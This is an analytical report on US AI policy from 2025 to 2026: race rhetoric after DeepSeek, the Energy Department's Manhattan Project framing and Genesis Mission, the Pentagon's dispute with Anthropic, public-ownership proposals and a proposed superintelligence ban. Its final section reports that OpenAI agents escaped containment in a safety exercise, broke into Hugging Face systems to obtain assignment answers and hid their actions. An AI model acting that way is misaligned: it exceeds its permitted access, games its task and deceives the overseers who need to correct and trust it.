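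Accounts of the rescinded order also differed. Rampell described it as an attempt to limit computing power and bar open-source AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* described it as having imposed basic safety reporting requirements. The second description is more accurate, since the order did not ban open models.

In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump declared at a "Winning the AI Race" event that America was going to win. The plan addressed several requests people had made after R1, but chip policy was inconsistent. The administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By the end of the year it was allowing exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum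 and Dung, 2026) notes this as one of several relaxations.

| Subject | What people asked for after R1 | What the administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Lower burdens on companies (Rampell) | Revoked Biden's order, and planned to remove federal rules and discourage state ones |
| Open models | Tax credits or faster write-offs for investment in them (CSIS) | Encouraged them in the Action Plan |
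| Chip exports | Narrower controls with better enforcement (CSIS) | Banned the H20, then allowed the H200 |
| Energy and data centres | More AI infrastructure (CSIS), a demand that OpenAI also made | Planned faster approval |
| Public research | Federal programmes to test models for bias (CSIS) | Created no new agency or fellowship scheme on the scale of 1958 |

The last row shows the sharpest difference from 1958. Rather than recruit a generation of scientists, the government set out early in 2025 to dismiss its probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI, according to Rendall and colleagues. Congress passed nothing like the education act. The closest thing to a public research programme was the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November.

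A reasonable defence of this difference is that in 1957 no private industry was ready to launch satellites, so the government had to pay, while in 2025 companies were already spending more on AI than any agency could. That explains why nobody needed a NASA for AI, but it is less convincing for education and basic research.

Democrats also talked about beating China. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to win the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China". Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language led the country to sacrifice regulation at home. In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres and loosen copyright limits on training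 data.

Other writers disputed the idea that AI was a race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objected that Washington was treating AI like the space race, as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) added that victories in the earlier races had not lasted long or meant much. That is a fair description of the American monopoly on the bomb, though it is too harsh on the Moon landing.

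### Ó hÉigeartaigh on the race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned against race rhetoric in 2018, could compare it with several years of Chinese policy by the time he wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The paper examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance. In a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that this story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

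He set out evidence for this view in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, who had already argued that China was betting on adoption instead of AGI. Most of the influential advisers to China's government doubted that AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not sufficient. In April 2025 the government passed a law to protect private businesses, a sign of looser state control. Chinese experts had also set up a government-supported counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and proposed international work on AI's risks.

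Transformer found no concerted government effort to gather China's advanced chips in one place. Several prominent Chinese scientists also believe that AGI will require a body that can act in the physical world, so they have less reason to devote all their resources to ever larger language models.

The obvious reply is that companies can race without their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could come within months of the American leaders. For an American official worried about who gets AGI first, it may not matter much that the Politburo prefers factory robots. Ó hÉigeartaigh's side can answer that ambition means little without funding. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek's success makes funding a less reliable guide to who is in contention.

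The race story could be true even though people who tell it stand to profit. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about Chinese policy is stronger than his evidence about motives, though it covers only what China does in public. Rendall and colleagues, who largely agree with him, include that qualification and cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also point out that America has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is in an all-out race. They worry most that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

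Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will compete in AI, but they reject the idea of a contest for AGI that leaves no room for cooperation on safety. Their position is compatible with believing that R1 was a serious commercial and military challenge.

### From Sputnik moments to DeepSeek moments

A year after the crash, the Sputnik comparison looked overblown. Nvidia's shares recovered most of their losses within weeks, and Nvidia later became the first company worth $5 trillion. CSIS and Rampell had both predicted that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips by making more uses affordable. By then, DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in the American App Store. At Davos in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, whose company competes with DeepSeek, called the episode "a massive overreaction in the West" and put the best Chinese work about six months behind. But Arthur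 Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, called the idea that China lagged a "fairy tale".

Siegler thought the comparison held up better if people took it literally. The United States was already close to reaching orbit in October 1957, so Sputnik sped up American efforts more than it redirected them. R1 did something similar for American companies, which had come to assume that progress simply meant spending more. R1 also helped China take the lead in open models.

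Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the question on 16 July 2026. It was the largest open model yet released, and the company promised that it would perform close to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026). *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts expected demand for computing power to keep growing. The comparison was now with DeepSeek rather than Sputnik, and it suggests a cheap, open model and nervous investors more than a military threat.

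Chinese state media preferred to avoid the Sputnik comparison. Three days before K3 appeared, People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributed talk of a new Sputnik moment to Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality". After the release, Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented K3 as a triumph of open source that belonged to the whole world. China has a practical interest in avoiding the comparison, because Americans who think they face another Sputnik are more likely to restrict its supply of chips. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, Chinese advances since DeepSeek had already intensified the debate in Washington over export controls, AI infrastructure and technology alliances.

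## The US Energy Department's "second Manhattan Project", 2025

Four weeks after the stock market's DeepSeek scare, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos, New Mexico, that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". Wright had been in office for three weeks and had previously run Liberty Energy, a fracking company. Company founders, columnists and a congressional commission had already made the comparison, but Wright was a member of the cabinet, and his department owned the laboratory that Oppenheimer had once directed. By the end of the year, President Trump had put the comparison into an executive order.

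### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

Wright visited Los Alamos on 24 February 2025. He praised the original Manhattan Project for beating America's enemies to the bomb in two and a half years and called it a "moonshot", borrowing a word from Apollo. Laskey reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'* that Wright said coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing".

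On 28 February, Energy Secretary Wright spoke at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium. He said "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and named China as the rival, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) used the phrase "a new Manhattan Project" instead.

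Greg Brockman of OpenAI stood beside him. They were launching a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", in which researchers at nine national laboratories spent a day trying leading AI models on scientific problems and judging the answers. OpenAI co-hosted the event, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* lists Anthropic as another participant. Brockman did not mention the Manhattan Project in his published statement, just as he had not in his testimony to Congress years earlier. He called science one of the most promising uses of AI and said that working closely with the government was "essential".

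Wright repeated the comparison several times in May. On the 20th he said "This is Manhattan Project 2" in a video quoted in Daily Kos' *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*. The next day he repeated the Los Alamos version to senators. On the 29th, according to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025), he called AI "the Manhattan Project of our time" while promoting the Doudna supercomputer. The department's X account posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and added in capital letters that the United States would win.

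On 15 July Wright wrote on X, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". That day in Pittsburgh, Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy, as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

It is unclear what the second Manhattan Project was at this stage. Wright used the name for a technology and for a race with China, on occasions ranging from a software trial to the unveiling of a supercomputer, but he did not attach a budget, deadline or finished product to it. He was also inconsistent about its military side. At Oak Ridge he talked about winning "the AI arms race", but less than three weeks later he said he hated that term because he expected AI to advance medicine and science for every country, according to The Washington Times (2025). He continued to compare AI with a bomb project after that.

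### Why the Energy Department

The department has a better claim to the comparison than most people who use it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, traced it back to the Manhattan Project, which became the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the commission in 1974 and was absorbed into the Energy Department three years later. Poneman thought the analogy between AI and atomic fission broke down "rather quickly", but that some of the bomb programme's surviving institutions could still be useful for AI.

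Those institutions include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the department's 17 national laboratories. Wright told the Senate that the department had four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. It also owns a great deal of land. At Oak Ridge, Kairos Power had already broken ground on an experimental nuclear plant on the former site of K-25, one of the wartime uranium plants. The department was also handing 920 acres to another company for a new enrichment complex.

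Wright's main interest was electricity. "AI is just an energy-intensive manufacturing industry," he said in March, one that takes electricity and "turns it into intelligence". On this view the race depended on power stations, and so on his department. Wright (2025), in *Testimony of Secretary Christopher Wright*, told the senators what he thought winning would take:

- more power from gas, coal, geothermal and nuclear plants, including small modular reactors
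- faster permits for power plants and transmission lines
- few restrictions on AI, or on the energy supplies its data centres needed
- more work at the national laboratories on AI, fast computers, quantum computing and fusion

The department also planned to let private developers build data centres and power plants on its land, according to its *What is Super Intelligence?*. At Oak Ridge, Wright had said that the government had to help industry "to run fast and hard, not put barriers in the way".

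An energy secretary would probably have wanted most of this even without AI, and Wright had campaigned for more fossil fuel production long before he took office. He can still be right about the bottleneck, because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of power. So did the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, a site the Army chose partly for its nearby hydroelectric dams. The comparison is a better guide to how large AI systems get built than one that focuses on a few brilliant physicists.

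The budget fit the Manhattan Project comparison less well. In the same testimony Wright defended cutting $1.148 billion from the department's Office of Science, which oversees Oak Ridge and many of the other laboratories, and $408 million from nuclear energy. He argued that the laboratories could do "more with less" and that he would protect priorities such as AI by dropping research on climate change and green energy. General Groves had not run the original project that way. Two-thirds of the money Wright requested, $30 billion of $45.1 billion, was for the agency that maintains nuclear warheads and naval reactors, the legacy of the first Manhattan Project.

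### The Genesis Mission order

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, published in full in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order opens by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a historic national effort, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to the same sentence, that project helped win the Second World War and laid the basis for the Energy Department and its laboratories. The comparison is limited to urgency and ambition and does not extend to cost, secrecy or state control.

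The order mainly aims to create a computing platform that combines the government's scientific data with supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories, so that AI agents can propose hypotheses and help test them. Trump gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing power, 120 days to choose initial data and models, 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The order committed no new money, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, and it uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times.

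The Genesis Mission is therefore a programme for using AI in science. Trump did not order anyone to build AGI, merge the AI companies or take over their research, and the order never mentions AGI. It promises faster "AI development and utilization", but the models it describes are for scientific fields such as biotechnology, fusion and materials. Among the projects the department later chose, one typical example applies AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants, and another aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours.

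Hendrix pointed out that the project resembled FASST, a 2024 Biden administration initiative that had also promised to bring together the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. Trump's officials gave their version a grander name and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

On the day of the launch, Wright cited both the Manhattan Project and Apollo in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that the mission was the largest mobilisation of the government's scientific apparatus "since the Apollo Project". The department also announced a goal that is not in the order, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That gives the mission a deadline, but economists still argue about how to measure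 research productivity, so the department could probably choose a measure that lets it declare success in 2035 whatever the results.

Secrecy is another difference, since Groves would not have let Manhattan Project scientists make their work public. The 2025 order does require vetting, cybersecurity and respect for classified information, and part of the work concerns nuclear weapons. But Darío Gil, the under secretary whom Wright put in charge, wrote with a co-author that same week that AI could be a true partner in science only if researchers opened their data, methods and code to public scrutiny.

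The vocabulary shifted again in 2026, when the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary described Trump's 2025 order as an effort to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", although the order refers to artificial intelligence. The fact sheet lists 297 research projects and 33 challenges, and its examples are the nuclear and grid projects, so the change was in the name. Readers could still easily conclude that the government had been building superintelligence for a year.

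### Stargate and the "almost small" Apollo

The largest AI project associated with the White House in 2025 was private. On 21 January, the day after Trump's inauguration, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in American data centres. By autumn OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025).

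That October, Brockman, who was in charge of the construction, told CNBC that the infrastructure needed for AGI "really makes programs like the Apollo program almost small in comparison", and called this "a really wild statement".

Apollo cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Stargate's announced budget was more than one and a half times that, and OpenAI's total commitments of $1.4 trillion were about four and a half times as much. Unlike NASA, which had spent its money and landed on the Moon, OpenAI was promising to spend money it mostly did not have. Its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year, and at that rate it would take more than a century to earn $1.4 trillion. Brockman expected more computing power to bring in more revenue. Analysts worried about the circular deals behind the plans, in which suppliers such as Nvidia invested in OpenAI, which then bought their chips.

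In 2015, Sam Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI" meant a few researchers in a spare building. By 2025, OpenAI, still a private company, had ambitions on the scale of the original Manhattan Project and Apollo programme.

### What 0.4% of GDP would buy

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were larger as a share of the economy than their total costs suggest. Each took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, which would have been about $120 billion in 2025.

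Companies have spent far more than this. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five technology giants would spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone at $720 billion to $740 billion. Those four spent over $210 billion between July and September, the equivalent of Apollo's peak year roughly every seven and a half weeks.

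Federal spending on AI is harder to add up because agencies count it differently and some military work is secret. The table uses the CSIS figure for civilian research and the Senate's draft budget for the Genesis Mission.

| | Dollars a year | Compared with $120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year as a share of today's GDP | $120 billion | |
| Stargate, average year of the announced plan | Up to $125 billion | About the same |
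| Five technology companies' infrastructure, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Seven times as much |
| Federal civilian AI research, 2025 | About $3.3 billion | About 1/36 |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | About $468 million | Less than 1/250 |

The company figure overstates AI investment in the United States because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries. But half of it would still be more than three times the peak of either programme. The federal figures are too low, mainly because they leave out the Pentagon, though military AI would have to cost well over $100 billion a year to close the gap.

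The Genesis Mission looks larger if pledges are counted. More than 15 agencies committed a total of more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that companies and other partners pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time and access to models instead of cash. If all of this were delivered in a single year, the total would be about 6% of $120 billion.

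Congress has given the mission less money than the slogan might suggest. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office in 2027, mostly for supercomputers, and both chambers rejected the request. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". FedScoop reported that the same budget request would have cut the Office of Science by 13%. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Clare Zhang (2026), Gil, unlike Groves, had to deny publicly that he was diverting other research money to his project.

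### Secrecy, dependence and subsidy

The writer Eric Ross replied fiercely to the department's May 2025 posts in *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams. Ross described the bomb programme as a warning about what happens when a state conscripts science. Its secrecy, Ross argued, bred fear and suppressed dissent, including Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan. Ross thought fear of China was now driving AI development, despite public warnings from AI pioneers, as fear of a Nazi bomb had driven the atomic scientists. Ross wanted a global effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology.

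Ross's criticism of the race rhetoric is well founded. Wright had said almost explicitly that the country must win because losing would be terrible, and he did not explain what winning would mean or how the country would avoid the dangers along the way. The charge of secrecy fits less well, because Wright made his case in press conferences and on social media, and he mostly asked for power plants. Any democratic deficit in American AI in 2025 came more from companies' private decisions than from a hidden government programme.

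Zhang Zhipeng made nearly the opposite complaint, that the state was too weak, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (2025), published in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post. In the 1940s, Zhang argued, the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Under the Genesis Mission it had gone from owner to "tenant", queueing to buy services from technology companies that it did not control or even understand.

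Some of Zhang's evidence comes from a careless reading of the order. He thought it required the energy secretary to "secure access" to companies' data. But "secure" is an adjective in the text, and the secretary must give researchers secure access to several kinds of data, including the government's own. Zhang also quoted an instruction to identify computing resources from industry but left out the federal resources listed before them in the same sentence. The government owns the laboratories, many of the computers and what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets.

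But his main point holds. The government does not make the strongest AI models, and a mission that depends on companies for $2.5 billion of computing time and models could suffer if those companies lost interest or raised their prices. DuPont, which built the wartime plutonium plant, had no customer for the plutonium except the government, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

CAFE, a legal and political commentary site, objected to the order as "industrial policy with national security branding". It said taxpayers would provide data and research money to chosen companies, and the government would decide later who could profit from the results. It also argued that Trump had bypassed Congress. Lawmakers had authorised Apollo and agreed to fund the Human Genome Project, while Roosevelt had hidden the bomb's cost only because the country was fighting a declared war.

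The constitutional worry now looks weaker than it did in November 2025, because Congress kept control of the money and refused most of what the White House wanted. The charge of favouritism is unproven. The mission's consortium grew to about 70 organisations, and so far the companies have publicly pledged help to the government. Any subsidy would more likely come as access to valuable public data or as patents on the laboratories' inventions, and outsiders cannot judge it until they see the terms.

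CAFE also assumed that the mission was part of a race to AGI, which the order's text does not support. The mistake is understandable, because the administration compared the science programme to the atomic bomb and opened its order by describing a race for dominance.

### A proposal for the Army

The administration defended the comparison mostly by pointing to urgency and China. Jake Kwon, an Army major general, and Benjamin Jensen, a defence researcher, made a more practical case for it in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. They argued that people remember the scientists but forget the Army, which bought the land, awarded the contracts, brought in roads and power, and built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. Major John Lansdale ran the project's counterintelligence, monitoring the sites and vetting the workers.

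Kwon and Jensen did not want to copy this exactly. They thought the mathematics and model designs behind AI were already well known, so progress would come from chips, data and refinement across a wide network of companies rather than from a secluded laboratory. The Army would help that network grow. Reserve and National Guard units could supply extra labour for data centres and power plants. Teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cyber specialists could show companies how foreign spies might get in. The Army could also train soldiers in AI, welding and wiring, skills they could later use in civilian jobs, as West Point graduates had once gone on to build railways.

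The history behind this is sound, since most of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Kwon and Jensen also noticed that tight security might convince rivals that an arms race was under way, a danger Wright did not discuss in his speeches. They wanted the Army's teams to manage rivals' perceptions.

It is less clear that the companies need soldiers to help with construction. They were already building quickly, even by the standards of the wartime Army, and their complaints were about permits and electricity. The proposal is stronger on security, since a company cannot easily match a foreign intelligence service on its own, but the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency already do some of this work. A general who concludes that AI is "a quintessentially Army problem to solve" also has an interest in promoting the Army, just as an energy secretary has an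 interest in presenting energy as the answer to AI.

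## Public ownership, task forces and a proposed ban in 2026

By 2026, American technology companies were already paying for several AI projects on the scale of Apollo, so the United States did not need to start one. Politicians argued instead about how far the government should control those companies, including what the armed forces could do with a finished model and who should own shares in its maker. By September, two members of Congress wanted to outlaw the most powerful kind of AI.

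### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already a willing military supplier. By its own account it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and defence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use.

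On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software without the company's consent.

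Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to the country and the other as essential to it. A product can be both, because an army may depend on a supplier it distrusts, but the department could not drop Anthropic as a supplier and force it to supply Claude at the same time.

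On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it and allowed six months for a handover to another provider. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

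The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. A contractor could still use Claude for its other work.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic closely resembled the thought experiment in which a private bomb maker refuses to let the Army use its product on Japanese cities, except that the Pentagon had another supplier. General Groves never faced such a refusal because the government owned the bomb. In 2026 the government was one of Anthropic's many customers. It used powers that no ordinary customer has, but these gave it no ownership of Claude and no say over when Anthropic trained its next model.

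### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company's challenge became two cases. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in one of them that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them and could state no reason to think it would sabotage its own model, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

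On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to label a supplier that refused such uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

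After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but it could not cut the company off from the rest of the government or from contractors' civilian business. This limited the state's power, but the penalty was still sizeable. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Katsas's worry should be taken seriously whatever Hegseth's motives were, because a commander has to know whether a system will work. Justice Department lawyers had told Lin that AI models were too large and opaque for the military to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. But their argument also helps Anthropic, because if nobody can inspect a model well enough to predict how its safeguards will behave in battle, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to choose targets.

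### Sanders and the comparison with oil

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted far more control than Hegseth had demanded. In a New York Times opinion article on 1 June, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that the companies had built AI from the writing, art, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He therefore proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in the companies' stock. The government would receive voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, and could use them to block decisions that hurt the public.

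Sanders cited as precedents Norway and Alaska, which put their oil revenues into public funds, and did not mention the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The choice of comparison changes the state's role, because a government that sees AI as a bomb wants to have it before anyone else does, while one that sees it as oil wants a share of the money and some control over how fast companies develop it, and has no particular need to beat China. Sanders said he wanted Americans to have "the ability to slow it down".

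Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A large company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public could own half of the AI business. Reason's hostile account, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), puts the threshold at $200 million in annual gross receipts, which would cover many firms smaller than OpenAI.

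Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans. But frontier developers such as OpenAI were spending more than they earned, so they had no profits to distribute. The fund could sell shares to make the payments, but it would then lose the voting rights that were a main reason for owning them.

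His office also said that if AI companies fell in value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A crash would still affect people who had come to rely on the annual payment.

A stake of exactly half would let the commission block a company's actions, such as releasing a dangerous model, but the private shareholders could block any orders the commission tried to give. The plan is therefore better suited to restraining AI companies than to directing a national programme.

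### A smaller stake, offered voluntarily

On 5 June Trump told reporters that he was discussing an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" with the AI companies. He said he had spoken to all of them. The remark surprised some of the leading firms, according to four people who spoke to the Washington Examiner for *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

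Sam Altman had pitched the idea of government equity in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, and senior officials had since held preliminary talks with him and other executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, according to a report by the news site NOTUS cited in Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). OpenAI had published a version of the idea in April, called a "Public Wealth Fund". Industry sources guessed at a stake of 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026).

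Trump had a precedent in the 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel that his administration had negotiated the year before. He wanted a stake in AI mostly to improve public opinion of it. If people benefited from AI's success, he said, "they're going to like it better".

Both plans would put AI shares in public hands, but they would have nearly opposite effects on the companies. Sanders wanted enough votes to overrule the founders. A gift of a few per cent would leave the founders in charge and give every voter a small financial interest in the companies' growth. It might also make officials less willing to regulate or tax companies whose dividends they were handing out. Altman, who in 2015 wanted a foundation to own whatever his "Manhattan Project for AI" built, was now offering the public a minority share.

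### Two arguments against state ownership

David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but blamed the AI industry for provoking it, and said he could "almost support" it as "a stupidity tax". He wrote that the industry's leaders had advertised enormous risks without explaining the benefits, and were now backing away from their predictions of mass unemployment too late to recover the public's trust.

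He was right that the industry's rhetoric had a political cost. A company that expects its product to transform the world gives people reason to ask why it should decide how. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb gives them more reason, because no country leaves its atomic bombs in private hands. Charles Jennings had used that fact in 2023 to argue for nationalization, and Altman himself had likened OpenAI's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. The warnings could still be true, and some of the people who gave them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, had left the companies to speak freely.

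Sacks mainly feared a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought conservatives would be its likely victims, and that a victory over China would be worth little if it left America with a Chinese-style social credit system. His objection applies to any public stake, however small, that gives the government control over the product. It applies equally to the Pentagon's demands in February, when the government owned no shares in a private company but tried to remove its limit on domestic surveillance.

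Adam Thierer made a more general case against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He distinguished "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, and wanted the country to reject both. He argued that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try and most fail, whereas a government that part-owned AI systems would end up choosing the firms, the technical methods and the uses. He thought people worried about AI could rely on broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead.

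Thierer uses "soft nationalization" to refer to ownership, whereas Cheng and Katzke used it in 2024 to refer to gradually tighter control. A government could easily have either without the other. By late 2026, the US government had tried some of this control but had not acquired any AI company.

His argument works well against Sanders's commission, whose members would vote on company decisions and face pressure from industries and interest groups. It is less convincing against a small stake without votes. It also assumes a market with many competing experiments, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman took the other side in the news outlet Zeteo, calling for the government to nationalize AI.

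### The nuclear comparison as a reason not to build

By September some members of Congress wanted to stop the most powerful AI rather than bring it into public ownership. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

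On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cited this incident when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments. Companies would also have to pause other advanced AI work until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

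Anyone who broke the proposed ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For most of the previous decade, Americans who compared AI to the bomb had wanted AI to be built, either to win a race or to study its dangers under guard. Sanders and Casar instead drew on the laws that keep people from making nuclear weapons.

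The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the proposed ban's penalty better than its policy. American law stops private citizens from building nuclear weapons, but the government has thousands. Sanders and Casar want nobody to have superintelligence, and would instruct the new department and the State Department to seek agreements against it abroad. Their proposal is closer to the treaty banning biological weapons. In 2023, by contrast, Ian Hogarth wanted governments to outlaw private attempts to build superintelligence so that a single guarded public laboratory could continue the work.

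The sponsors tried to give prosecutors a definition they could use by also prohibiting what the sponsors call precursor characteristics. These include a system's ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders includes subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks in its own list of dangerous capabilities.

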